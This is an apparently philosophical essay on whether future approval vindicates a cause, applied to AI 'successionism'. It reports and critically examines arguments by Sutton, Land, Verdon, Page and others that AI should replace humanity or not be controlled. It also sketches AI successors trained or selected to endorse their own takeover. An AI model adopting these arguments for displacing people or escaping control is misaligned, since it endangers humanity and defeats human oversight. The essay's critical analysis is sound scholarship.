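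| What you learn | How many of 100 right causes fit | How many of 100 wrong causes fit | Probability that the cause is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later people approve after thinking it over | 80 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Later people approve after conquest or indoctrination | 90 | 90 | 0.50 |
| A forecaster who is right 70% of the time says that later people will approve after thinking it over | 62 | 46 | 0.57 |

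Conquest makes approval more common but worthless as evidence. If the winners execute dissenters and write the schoolbooks, nine people in ten may come to approve of whatever the winners did. The winners would have got the same approval for a wrong cause, so it leaves the probability that their cause was right at 0.5. Somebody who saw only the opinion polls would still be more impressed by this approval than by the approval of people who had thought it over.

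Suppose a forecaster is right 70 per cent of the time about whether later people will approve of a cause. Of the 80 right causes that they will approve of, he correctly picks out 56. He also wrongly predicts approval for 6 of the other 20, which makes 62. For the wrong causes, he predicts approval for 28 of the 40 that later people will approve of and 18 of the 60 that they won't, which makes 46. His prediction of approval therefore raises the probability that a cause is right to 62/108, or about 0.57. Jurors and senators always have to rely on forecasts like this, because they must decide before later generations have judged. A forecaster who was right 70 per cent of the time about public opinion in forty years would be remarkably good.

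If a second generation considers the question afresh and also approves, the same method raises the probability from 0.67 to 0.8. If its members only inherit the opinion, the probability stays at 0.67, so a thousand years of agreement may be no stronger evidence than the approval of one generation.

Your initial confidence also matters. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that slavery is wrong and learns that people in 2300 approve of it. Even if she trusts them as much as the people who thought it over, she should raise her estimate of the chance that slavery is right only from 1 to about 2 per cent. She would probably do better to conclude that something has gone badly wrong by 2300.

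I have no wish to hide how much the example assumes.

Later approval counts as evidence only because of the gap between 80 and 40, and someone who relies on that gap needs grounds for thinking that later generations approve of right causes more often than wrong ones.

### Huemer on the liberal trend

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, thinks the historical record gives grounds for treating the judgement of later generations as evidence of what is right. *A liberal realist answer to debunking skeptics* (Huemer 2016) replies to philosophers who hold that our moral beliefs come from genes and culture, and that these are poor guides to moral truth. The blog post *Testing Moral Progress* quotes his description of how attitudes have changed. He says people today find the mainstream views of earlier centuries on war, slavery, torture, execution, women's suffrage and colonisation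 shocking, and he thinks it is hard to name an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. He adds that the trend has lasted for millennia, has accelerated in the last two centuries and affects almost every country.

Huemer argues that the sceptics cannot explain why the moral beliefs of different societies have moved towards one coherent outlook, which he calls liberalism and which centres on equal respect for persons and opposition to needless violence. If culture shaped moral beliefs without regard to truth, we might expect different societies' beliefs to change in different directions. He concludes that people are becoming more liberal because liberalism is objectively correct. Similarly, if mapmakers started with very different charts of a coast and ended up drawing the same one, the best explanation would probably be that the coast has that shape.

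Part of the trend may be an illusion. If moral opinions drifted at random, those of 1900 would still tend to be closer to today's than those of 1500, because they would have had less time to drift. Every generation would therefore see its ancestors' views slowly approaching its own. Huemer's point about coherence is a fair answer, since random drift on ten separate issues would be unlikely to produce ten opinions that fit a single principle.

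The record is also less steady than he suggests. English law had about 50 capital offences in 1688 and over 200 by the early nineteenth century. European courts resumed judicial torture in the thirteenth century and used it for about five hundred years. These setbacks lasted much longer than the forty years the daughter is trying to look ahead, even if a defender can call them temporary.

The more serious problem is that other causes could have pushed many opinions in the same direction. One rival explanation is that many people support liberal values because they gain from them, and richer states get better at suppressing violence. Hopster, in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the history fits Huemer's theory less well than Huemer claims and makes better sense if there are no moral truths independent of what people think. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*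 makes a similar point about an earlier argument from agreement. People may come to agree for reasons unrelated to debate about what is true, so anyone who appeals to their agreement first needs a real history of how it came about.

Later opinion can still be useful evidence when it comes from self-interest. If most people come to support universal suffrage because they want the vote themselves, they have still noticed something morally important, that governments neglect people who cannot vote. Some philosophers think moral truths are truths about enlightened self-interest, and they can welcome a self-interested explanation of why opinion changed. But this explanation suggests that later opinion will be a better guide on some questions than on others. It should be fairly good on torture, because anybody might end up in a police cell, but much worse on the treatment of farm animals, who cannot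 join a movement, or on a policy that benefits most people by ruining a few.

### Moral progress as learning

Later people could also be better judges without discovering any truths of the kind Huemer believes in. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), denies that moral progress requires such truths, but still thinks that social change is biased towards improvement. In his account, societies pass on their norms and institutions through filters that favour better ones. Groups grow and let more people cooperate on fair terms, science discredits supposed differences between races, and people try new ways of living and show that an old rule was unnecessary. Institutions store what people learn, so each generation can add to it.

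Sauer also rejects the argument from growing agreement. He thinks people in different cultures and periods have always agreed about the basic values, so there is no growing agreement for Huemer to explain.

Sauer places moral progress in institutions and not in people's minds, which affects how far the judgement of later generations counts as evidence. An average doctor today cures more patients than the best doctor of 1800 because she has antibiotics and a laboratory, but she may be no cleverer. Likewise, the people of 2070 may live under fairer laws than ours and still be no better than us at moral questions their institutions have not yet dealt with. In that case, the daughter should give more weight to how well their laws on smacking have worked than to what they say about smacking in a survey.

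The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi also thinks of progress as learning, in *Critique of Forms of Life* (2014) and later work. She treats a form of life, such as the family or a way of organising work, as an attempt to solve problems. When it runs into a crisis, people may learn from it and change the arrangement, or block the learning and repeat the failure in a new form. A historian can therefore call a change progress without knowing where history will end, for example by asking whether a town that had a violent strike did something about wages or just arrested the organisers.

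In the Oxford thesis *On Progress*, Wilkinson (2025) rejects this approach as too indeterminate and not critical enough. For example, a slaveholding state that fears a revolt can set up patrols, which solves the problem from the owners' point of view. Jaeggi could say that the owners have refused to learn, because the slaves' suffering was part of the problem. That seems right, but describing the problem that way already assumes that the slaves' suffering matters. So even if learning shows that people have got better at something, we still need a moral judgement to say whether it was worth getting better at.

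In *Backslide* (2024), Nicholas Smyth of Fordham University (not the Nicholas Smith who wrote for *Think*) starts from recent attempts to identify the conditions that help societies gain moral knowledge. He argues that if those conditions recede, we should expect societies to lose it. Suppose a free press and daily contact between ethnic groups taught people to reject segregation. A later generation with censored news and separate schools might then know less than we do about the morality of segregation, and the mother would be right to ignore its opinion of her.

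Most philosophers who defend progress now claim much less for it than Hegel did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes an emerging consensus that progress is possible but open-ended, local and non-linear. If progress is local, the abolition of slavery is weak evidence that the next change in drug laws or voting ages will be an improvement. The daughter would need evidence about how people change their minds about children in particular.

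### Eugenics and the forecasts of 1921

Eugenics aimed to improve the human population by controlling who had children, and many reformers in the early twentieth century regarded it as the future. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld a similar law in Virginia by eight votes to one. Louis Brandeis, a leading liberal on the court, voted with the majority, and the dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic. American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people.

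These reformers could have made a good case that they were on the right side of history. Scientists and universities supported them, and many of their opponents were priests. Someone in 1907 who correctly predicted how educated people would judge the Indiana law twenty years later would have predicted that most of them would approve of it.

Later judgement still has some value as evidence, because the people who now condemn eugenics are also a later generation. Eugenics is better evidence against predicting what later generations will think from what advanced people think today. In 1921 Marie Stopes opened a birth-control clinic in London and founded the Society for Constructive Birth Control and Racial Progress. She believed in contraception and in sterilising people she considered unfit, and thought both were modern. Later generations kept contraception but rejected eugenics, and the charity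 named after her dropped her name in 2020. Both ideas were gaining support in 1921, so nobody could have told from that alone which would last.

New Humanist describes a recent forecast that most progressives would dislike. The ethicist Karen Swallow Prior suggested that in fifty years people would find most abortions morally unthinkable, because reliable contraception would be easier to get and better images would show human features in early foetuses. Many people expect the opposite. Each side can tell a plausible story in which its view wins, and it would be odd for a voter who was unsure about abortion to settle the matter by deciding which story was more likely.

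### Allen on who tells the story

In *The End of Progress* (2016), the American philosopher Amy Allen criticises justifying present values by telling a story about how people arrived at them. Her targets include the German critical theorists Jürgen Habermas and Axel Honneth, whom she reads as arguing that modern European ideas of freedom and equality deserve our trust partly because they came out of a long process of learning. Allen objects that this treats Europeans as having learned what everyone else has yet to learn. European governments used much the same story to justify ruling colonies. John Stuart Mill, usually a defender of liberty, wrote in 1859 that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" as long as it aimed at their improvement.

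The story is also circular if its tellers judge the past by their own values. They score earlier societies on how close each came to modern equality, find that the scores rise over time, and then cite the rise as support for modern equality. A society that valued obedience above all could use the same method to conclude that Europe had been in decline since the Reformation.

Allen does not want people to give up equality. She thinks they can aim for progress without relying on the claim that history so far has been progress. They can hold to their values while admitting that they have no standpoint outside history from which to prove them. Wilkinson defends her approach and adds an idea from the political theorist Michael Walzer, who thought that critics should start from values their own society already holds.

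Her criticism particularly weakens Huemer's point that the trend's spread to almost every country counts in favour of liberalism. Many of those countries got their courts, schools and constitutions from European empires, so their agreement is partly the kind that follows conquest, like the 90 approvals in the example. But people in the colonies also used ideas of equality against their rulers, which no empire was teaching them to do. In 1950 India's new constitution abolished untouchability, a practice much older than British rule. Indians such as B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into an untouchable caste and chaired the committee that drafted the constitution, had concluded from their own experience and by argument that untouchability should end.

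### When later opinion counts

Later opinion of a cause is evidence only if people form it for reasons that bear on whether the cause is right. They may have seen its results, heard from people it harmed, or found a mistake in an old argument. Growing up with a law or following a fashion is not such a reason. The same requirement would apply if the later judges were AI systems. Some cases fall in between. In forty years, people may approve of identity cards because they care less about privacy than we do, even if both generations agree on every fact about how the cards work. Wilkinson reports Isaiah Berlin's view that there is no higher standard for comparing whole scales of values. If Berlin was right, we cannot assume that the later generation has weighed privacy better than we have.

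To count as evidence, the opinion also has to be independent of who won. One test is to compare places where the struggle ended differently or hardly took place. Slavery ended through a revolution in Haiti, a vote of Parliament in Britain, a civil war in the United States and an act of the legislature in Brazil in 1888. People in all four countries now condemn it, so their opinion can't simply be a result of the Union army's victory. Eugenics is a less clear case. Germany's defeat did much to discredit it, though losing a war is no argument against a practice. Sweden and several American states still sterilised people for decades after 1945. Victims' accounts of their treatment and geneticists' findings about inheritance would have counted against eugenics whoever had won the war.

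Finally, a forecast of later opinion adds evidence only if it draws on something other than present opinion. If the daughter expects people to reject smacking because her own generation rejects it, she is counting her generation's opinion twice, since her mother has already taken it into account and was not persuaded.

This last condition is hard to meet. Suppose the daughter predicts that people will turn against smacking because long-term studies will show that it makes children more anxious. If she has good grounds for expecting that result, she can give them to her mother now, and they would be reasons against smacking even if later generations never cared. Otherwise, she is mostly guessing from the trend. She might rely on an expert whose reasons she cannot follow, but then she is trusting the judgement of someone alive today.

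In a 2010 newspaper article, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah suggested a more useful way to think about future condemnation. He asked what practices such as slavery had in common before people turned against them. He found that the arguments against them were usually already familiar, that their defenders tended to appeal to tradition or necessity instead of making a moral case, and that people who benefited avoided learning the details. He thought prisons and factory farming showed similar signs. People can look for these signs without predicting the future, and someone who notices that she has been avoiding the details of a practice has a reason to look at them whether or not later generations condemn it.

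## The case for welcoming AI as humanity's successor

Journalists and bloggers now call people who welcome AI succession "successionists". According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), they believe that AI is our rightful heir and could become our moral superior, so we should hand the world over to it even if that leads to our extinction. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the article, had attended an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences the previous September. The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American policy on AI.

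Nobody seems to know how many successionists there are. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay in which Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, says they are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) repeats Lanier's claim that some of them think it unethical to have human babies, because babies attach their parents to the biological world.

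### Sutton on the next stage of the universe

Richard Sutton is probably the most eminent researcher to welcome AI succession. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk at UCLA in February, Sutton (2026) describes AI as an "inevitable next big step" for the universe, "in which case it should be embraced".

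On its own, that sentence has the same gap as the columnist's argument for identity cards. The word "step" doesn't fill it. People usually take steps towards somewhere they want to go, but a step in the development of the universe can be a disaster for us, as it will be if anyone is still on Earth when the Sun swells up and burns it in several billion years.

Sutton gives his reasons in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. After a four-part argument that succession is inevitable, he divides the history of the universe into stages in which dust became stars, stars made planets, life arose, and living things are now giving rise to designed entities. He calls plants, animals and people replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence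 is. Once engineers do know, they can design minds, and those minds can design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud to have started this, and he regards it as a success in humanity's effort, over thousands of years, to understand the mind.

Discovering how intelligence works would certainly be an achievement. But people could make the discovery and stay in charge, just as a biologist can work out how a virus spreads without releasing it. Present systems also fit Sutton's description poorly, because developers train them on huge amounts of data instead of designing them part by part, and cannot yet explain much of what goes on inside them. (Sutton could answer that he has later systems in mind, since he thinks today's large language models are a dead end.)

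Sutton also thinks of AIs as humanity's offspring. He told Patel that we can choose to celebrate their achievements as our children's, or to say that they are not us and be horrified. If the choice is open, he needs a reason for choosing pride. In the Wall Street Journal essay he asks whether a parent would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Few parents would, but most would want somebody to stop a grown-up son who started killing people. Few people would call it succession if he killed his parents to get their house.

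Sutton's most serious reason is that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 conference session at which he made this argument. He thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define them. Since people with different goals manage to live together, he saw no need for AI systems to share all of ours. He suggested treating some AI systems more like citizens than tools, but made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars.

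BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a 2025 speech in which Sutton compared calls to pause AI or limit its computing power with governments' attempts to control speech and trade. He thinks fear drives both. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. In September 2025, he told a conference in Shanghai that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

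If AI systems come to have feelings and wishes of their own, Sutton is probably right that it would be wrong to own them. But this is an argument for freeing them, which does not require anybody else to disappear. Abolitionists asked slave-owners only to give up their slaves. Freed AI systems would also have to obey laws, as citizens do, including laws against seizing power. And a company that worries about enslaving such beings can decide not to make them.

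Cooperation is an attractive model while both sides gain from it, but it protects the weaker side only as long as the stronger side needs something from the weaker one. American farmers and their horses worked together for generations. After tractors and lorries arrived, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from over 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

### Moravec, Land, Verdon and Page

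Sutton has quoted Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec predicted that machines would match people before the middle of this century and might then quickly displace us. This did not alarm him much, because he thought of them as "ourselves in more potent form". He advised us to give the machines every advantage and bow out when we could no longer contribute. Moravec approved of the machines because he expected them to inherit what is valuable in us, so he would have had less reason to approve if they had inherited only our ability to win.

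The British philosopher Nick Land became known in the 1990s for accelerationism, the view that the process by which capitalism and technology drive each other forward should speed up. Science and Culture's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a hostile summary of an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, describes Land as believing that capitalism is uniquely suited to create a superintelligence and bring about human extinction. In Lê's account, Land attacks human narcissism by arguing that, because everyone dies and none of our values will survive, we have no business thinking that the universe revolves around us.

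Lê's summary gives a reason for modesty, but not for preferring the machine. If a value is worthless because it will not last forever, the superintelligence's values are worthless too, since the stars that power it will burn out. Land himself supplies another premise in a 2013 blog post, *Against Orthogonality*. He argued that an intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that pursues any other goal, so competition will select for it. He then asked, "Do you really want to fight this?" If the question is about tactics, it is an appeal to futility. Land seems to mean more, because he regards the drive to become more intelligent as the only goal that does not undermine itself, and his evidence is that intelligences with this drive outcompete the rest.

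Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Vox quotes him calling it a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He thinks that people should help this process by building advanced AI as fast as possible, and that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The movement's founding notes take their physics from Jeremy England, who has studied how matter arranges itself to absorb and disperse energy.

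Even if England's theory is right, it describes what matter tends to do, not what is good. A wildfire also disperses energy very efficiently. It is also unclear why anyone should help bring about something that is bound to happen anyway. Stammler's objection that nobody forms a party to promote an eclipse was unfair to Marx, but it seems fairer when applied to Verdon's appeal to thermodynamics. Some venture capitalists have been more receptive. Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator put money into Verdon's company.

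Larry Page, who co-founded Google, has not published his view, so it is known only from other people's accounts. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark heard Page argue at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. In Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), Page adds that if people let digital minds be free, the outcome is almost certain to be good. He also accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing. Page's prediction of a good outcome connects two separate claims, that this step is natural and that it is desirable.

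Musk may have changed his mind since. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, says that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the post terrifying, took Musk to mean that machines should replace people. Musk called the spread of superintelligence a success, which is a value judgement he would have to defend however likely that spread is. He didn't say in the post that it is inevitable, or what should happen to people afterwards.

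Other people in the industry make the same prediction but do not welcome the outcome. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed man who builds AI at a large laboratory. He told her that superintelligence can no longer be stopped and will end up ruling humanity permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome", though he fears it less than everybody dying.

| Who | Prediction | Reason for approving | Advice | Nearest claim |
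|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | AI or augmented humans will take over | It fulfils the search to understand intelligence and may make a better universe | Embrace it and cooperate | Direction, although his 2026 abstract gives only inevitability |
| Moravec | Robots will surpass and may displace us | They are our children and carry on what we are | Help them, then bow out | Direction |
| Land | Capitalism will produce superintelligence and end humanity | Only the drive to greater intelligence survives competition | Don't fight it | Standard |
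| Verdon | The universe favours ever more intelligent systems | It is good to serve that tendency | Build AI as fast as possible | Standard or direction |
| Page, as others report him | Digital life is the next step in evolution | Free digital minds will almost certainly do good | Don't restrain them | Direction |
| The developer Teslo quotes | Superintelligence will rule us | None | Resignation | Futility |

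None of them relies mainly on the evidence claim, that our successors' approval would show we had been right to give way.

### A cruel successor, or an unconscious one

We can give people who welcome AI as humanity's successor the same bad-winner test as Marx and Popper's revolutionary, by supposing that the predicted winner is plainly bad. In one version, the AI that takes over is cruel and keeps billions of conscious beings in pain because its training happened to reward it for doing so. In the other, the AI builds factories across the galaxy and solves every problem in mathematics, but it has no experiences and nobody else exists. Someone who would still approve holds the standard claim. Anyone who would not is relying on another value, which Popper's argument does not affect.

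Patel put something close to the first version to Sutton, pointing out that the Nazis were human and that we would worry about handing power to a future generation if we thought they would be Nazis. Calling AIs our offspring therefore does little to settle whether we should hand power to them.

Sutton replied that most people have no influence over who controls governments or atom bombs anyway. He had made this point before, in Faggella's interview *Richard Sutton*, an episode titled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Even if this is true, people with no influence over the Nazis could still see that they were evil. Sutton then said that how people feel about change depends on how they feel about the present, which he considers pretty bad. Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s might have had good reason to be sick of the tsar, but should still have asked what kind of change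 the Bolsheviks wanted.

Sutton then gave his best reply. He agreed that we should try to make the future good, but he thought people shouldn't feel entitled to have things always go well for them just because they were here first. In his view, no species on one planet should expect to decide how everything evolves. He argued that people will end up fighting if everyone insists on their own plan for the world, so they do better to focus on their families and the goals they can affect. He added the condition that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

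This argument has considerable merit, because few of us would want to live under rules that the people of 1500 had fixed for all time, and our descendants may feel the same about ours. But a person can object to being killed by a machine without trying to control the universe or having any opinion about the year 3000. Sutton's warning also applies to the successor, because a single AI that took over everything would impose its plan on everybody else.

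Sutton is not a moral futurist, because he requires change to be voluntary, and an AI that seized power by force would fail that condition. The condition is also hard to reconcile with his advice. Samuel thinks the average person would find the successionists' answers repugnant, and if she is right, most people would not volunteer. Sutton calls succession inevitable because he thinks nobody can organise humanity to prevent it, so it would happen to unwilling people too.

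In the Wall Street Journal essay, Sutton was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. He said that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought, "it would be OK". Here he drops the condition about consent but still sets a standard that a winning AI could fail, because a cruel AI might make the universe much worse. He therefore has to say what makes a universe good. He calls humans the most interesting part of it at present and can imagine something more interesting, but a cruel AI that fought a thousand wars might also be very interesting.

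An unconscious successor is harder for Sutton to rule out. He likes the definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, under which a system can be highly intelligent whatever its goals are and whether or not it feels anything. He often says that AI should learn from "experience", but by this he means a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, which a thermostat that adjusted itself to a numerical score would also have. If he values intelligence in this sense for its own sake, he should accept an unconscious successor, unless he also values something else that would make such a successor a waste.

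The same question divides the others. Land would apparently approve of either winner, as long as it was the most intelligent, so he is the clearest moral futurist among them. Verdon's founding notes refer to carrying "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars, and the slash leaves the answer open. Page expected good results, so he can reject a cruel winner, but then he was wrong to say that nobody should restrain digital minds. If by "let the best minds win" he meant that whichever minds win are the best, he is making the standard claim.

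Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* is more specific about what a successor would have to be like. In it, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AIs that are conscious and distinct individuals. He notes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, which existing AIs lack. He also thinks curiosity alone proves little, because a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn everything into paperclips, would study physics to make better paperclip machines but might have no use for music.

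### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the New York symposium and an earlier one in a San Francisco mansion. He wants people to create what he calls a worthy successor, an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life. He says it should be conscious and keep discovering new kinds of value, as life has done since the first cells. He calls this open-ended power of life "potentia". In New York he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry the flame further.

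Faggella applies the bad-winner test to his own view. He thinks a machine that won would be a disaster if it weren't conscious, or if it filled the galaxy with copies of a single dull thought. So while Verdon wants to go as fast as possible, Faggella has called for governments to coordinate, because a race between companies could produce an unworthy machine. He thinks something will replace us sooner or later, but he doesn't treat this as evidence that the replacement would be good.

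Popper's argument therefore doesn't apply to Faggella, who has to defend his values directly. One difficulty is that nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. A system trained on human writing could describe a sunset movingly whether or not it felt anything, so humanity might mistakenly hand over to an unconscious machine, with nobody left to notice the error.

Faggella's comparison with a flame also supports less than he wants. People can light a second torch without putting out the first, so the comparison could equally support creating conscious AIs that live alongside us. He might answer that a universe under human control would never realise more than a tiny part of what is possible. He would then be claiming that future experiences are valuable enough to outweigh the lives and wishes of people who exist now. Some philosophers would accept this if the numbers were large enough. Others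 think we have no duty to bring happy beings into existence, and certainly no duty to die so that they can exist.

David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, writes that he used to believe something similar and no longer does. He still grants that there is no scientific or engineering reason why humans must always be superior to machines. He is probably right, but this is a claim about ability, and greater ability doesn't by itself entitle machines to succeed us. Calculators have been better than people at long division since the 1970s, and nobody thinks this entitles them to what people own.

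### Successors as judges of their own victory

If AI replaces humanity completely, only the AIs that replaced it will be left to judge whether that was right. Successionists who hope that later generations will vindicate them, as they vindicated the abolitionists, could therefore get that verdict only from the winners.

The usual problem with the judgement of history would be worse if AI completely replaced humanity, because nobody would be left on the losing side and there would be no other country to compare with. After most wars, some of the losers survive, or at least their relatives abroad do, and historians can compare countries where the struggle ended differently, as they can with slavery.

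The successors might approve of their victory because of how people trained them. Companies already shape how their systems talk about AI, and a company that prefers reassuring answers can reward them during training. If later systems learn from the writings of earlier ones, they may keep giving the same answers long after the company is gone. However the change had gone, they would report that it was for the best, and they would mean it if they can be sincere.

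Competition could produce the same agreement without anybody intending it. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all AI systems think the takeover was wrong and leave part of the Earth alone out of respect for the people who lived there. The other half approve of the takeover and use everything, so their number relative to the first group grows by 10 per cent a year. After fifty years there are about 117 approving systems for every disapproving one. Over 99 per cent of systems would then think the takeover was right, though none of them had learned anything new about it. Their approval would be no better evidence that it was right than the approval of a conquered people.

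But if our AI successors concluded, against their training and their interests, that they should never have replaced us, that would be rather good evidence that the replacement was wrong, though it would come too late to help us. The descendants of winners do sometimes condemn what their ancestors did. In 2008 the Australian government apologised to Aboriginal people whom earlier governments had taken from their families as children. Survivors of that policy had testified. No human could testify after our extinction, but the successors could still read our letters and diaries.

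A successionist who says "they will thank us for it" has given us no reason to agree, even if the prediction is correct. To persuade anyone, he needs reasons that people can examine before the change happens, such as evidence that the systems are conscious or that they treat weaker beings well.

### Critics and the replies to them

Samuel's main objection in Vox is that value never comes from a cosmic vantage point, because it is "always value to someone", and that people are valuable to themselves. The objection is aimed at successionists who, like Sutton in his interview, take the universe's point of view instead of the human one. The universe has no preferences. When the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote of "the point of view of the Universe", he meant that one individual's good matters no more than another's, which means the good of every person alive still counts in full.

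A successionist can answer that conscious AIs would be someone too, so a future full of them could have value even without us. Samuel's argument doesn't rule this out, and she admits that the usual kind of humanism is inadequate. Humans have always changed, and farming has reshaped our jaws, so it would be odd to insist that people should look the same in a million years. Her argument is a stronger objection to killing people than to everything that might come after them.

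Page's charge of speciesism is meant to block even that objection. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970 for prejudice against animals because of their species, by analogy with racism. The charge would be fair against someone who thought a conscious AI's pain didn't matter because the AI was not human. But a person can give an AI's pain the same weight as her own and still object to AIs replacing humanity by force, since that would kill some eight billion conscious beings who want to live, and the AIs' greater enjoyment of life would not justify killing them.

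Futurism argues that the successionist position is inconsistent because it treats humanity as a disposable stepping-stone while assuming that intelligent and conscious beings matter enormously. The two views don't strictly contradict each other, since someone could think that humans matter only until they have produced their successors. But finishing that role wouldn't make it acceptable to kill them, and anyone who thinks conscious beings matter needs a very good reason to be relaxed about losing all the ones we know of.

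In *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, a 2024 series of essays, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the hope that more intelligent beings will also be morally better. He describes a distrust of both nature and intelligence by itself, which he calls deep atheism. Evolution produced parasites as well as parental love, and a mind can become much better at achieving its goals without its goals becoming morally better. If this is right, Page has no grounds for being almost certain that free digital minds will do good.

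Carlsmith also noticed that the same distrust applies to people. If a superintelligence with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, then giving another human being unlimited power might ruin it too, since that person's values also differ from ours. Sutton could use this to reply to his critics, because it shows that keeping humans in charge doesn't guarantee a good future. Patel had already conceded this when he talked about the Nazis. But doubts about both humans and AI are hardly a reason to hand control to AI, which we know less about, especially when the handover may be permanent.

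Émile Torres, a philosopher and perhaps the most persistent critic of these ideas, calls them "digital eugenics". The eugenicists of the last century wanted some groups of humans to prevail over others, and Torres thinks the new ones want a new species to take over. The comparison is harsh, and Sutton could fairly object that he wants change to be voluntary. But it fits the biologist who told Samuel over drinks that only a select group of people would make it to the next stage of evolution.

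In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the word "successionism" hides how common the underlying attitude is. Many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate machines but hope to become posthuman themselves, by merging with AI or uploading their minds to computers. Some also expect ordinary humans to survive, which Torres calls the coexistence view and considers implausible. Torres argues that posthumans would run everything and would have little reason to keep humans, who would be useless to them and would use up resources.

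The question is a good one, but it assumes that posthumans would keep only what is useful. People protect national parks and care for elderly relatives for other reasons. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google went further in a 2023 discussion with Sutton, reported by Rifat, and said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is too optimistic. The first settlers of New Zealand wiped out the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, within about two centuries, mostly by hunting them for food. Smarter beings have sometimes preserved weaker ones and sometimes destroyed them, so it matters a great deal what a successor would be like.

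People who hope to join their successors by uploading their minds may not be able to. In the 2025 article, Torres argues that an uploaded mind would not be the person it was copied from, because computers could run two copies at once, one in France and one in China, and the original person could hardly be in both places. Philosophers disagree about this, but anyone who welcomes succession because they expect to take part in it should want to know the answer beforehand.

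In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, argues that people who build AI would like to think of their work as heroic but also suspect that it could kill their families or make them irrelevant. Believing that replacement is desirable, heroic or at least inevitable relieves this discomfort, so he expects such beliefs to spread whether or not they are true. A researcher at a major AI company, talking with Samuel on a hotel balcony, cheerfully told her that it was all right if humans did not survive, because human writing had trained the machines and so the human spirit would live on.

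Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't refute it, as Popper's and Orwell's remarks about cowardice showed. Successionists can also explain their opponents' belief in the same way. Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that they describe loyalty to humans as a "mind virus", and evolution would have favoured parents who thought their own children more important than machines. But Kulveit's explanation does affect how much we should trust agreement among people who build AI. If a hundred researchers at the same companies come to welcome AI succession, and the view comforts all of them, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had each reached it against their own wishes.

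## Whether replacement by AI is inevitable, and what would follow if it were

Most people who welcome AI succession take its arrival for granted. Sutton is one of the few who argue for it, and he gave Patel his reasons in four steps:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
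- They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to build superintelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent agents around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" (people who have used AI to extend their abilities) is inevitable. He allowed that the outcome could be good or bad. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument. Sutton also presented them at the Shanghai conference that month, where, according to the Shanghai government, he told the audience to embrace AI "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure". The four steps don't include any claim that succession is good, so that advice has to rest on his separate reasons for valuing it.

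### Whether the four steps hold

Sutton is right that nobody runs the world, but governments have controlled dangerous technologies without a world government. For AI, it may be enough if the few companies that can build the most advanced systems, mostly American and Chinese, agree to hold back, or if governments force them to. These companies need advanced chips that very few factories can make. Sutton's point would be much stronger if anyone could build a superintelligence on a home computer, which may become possible as chips and training methods improve.

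Sutton also opposes pausing AI, the kind of coordination he expects to fail. If enough people take his advice, humanity will fail to coordinate, but that would not show that it had no choice.

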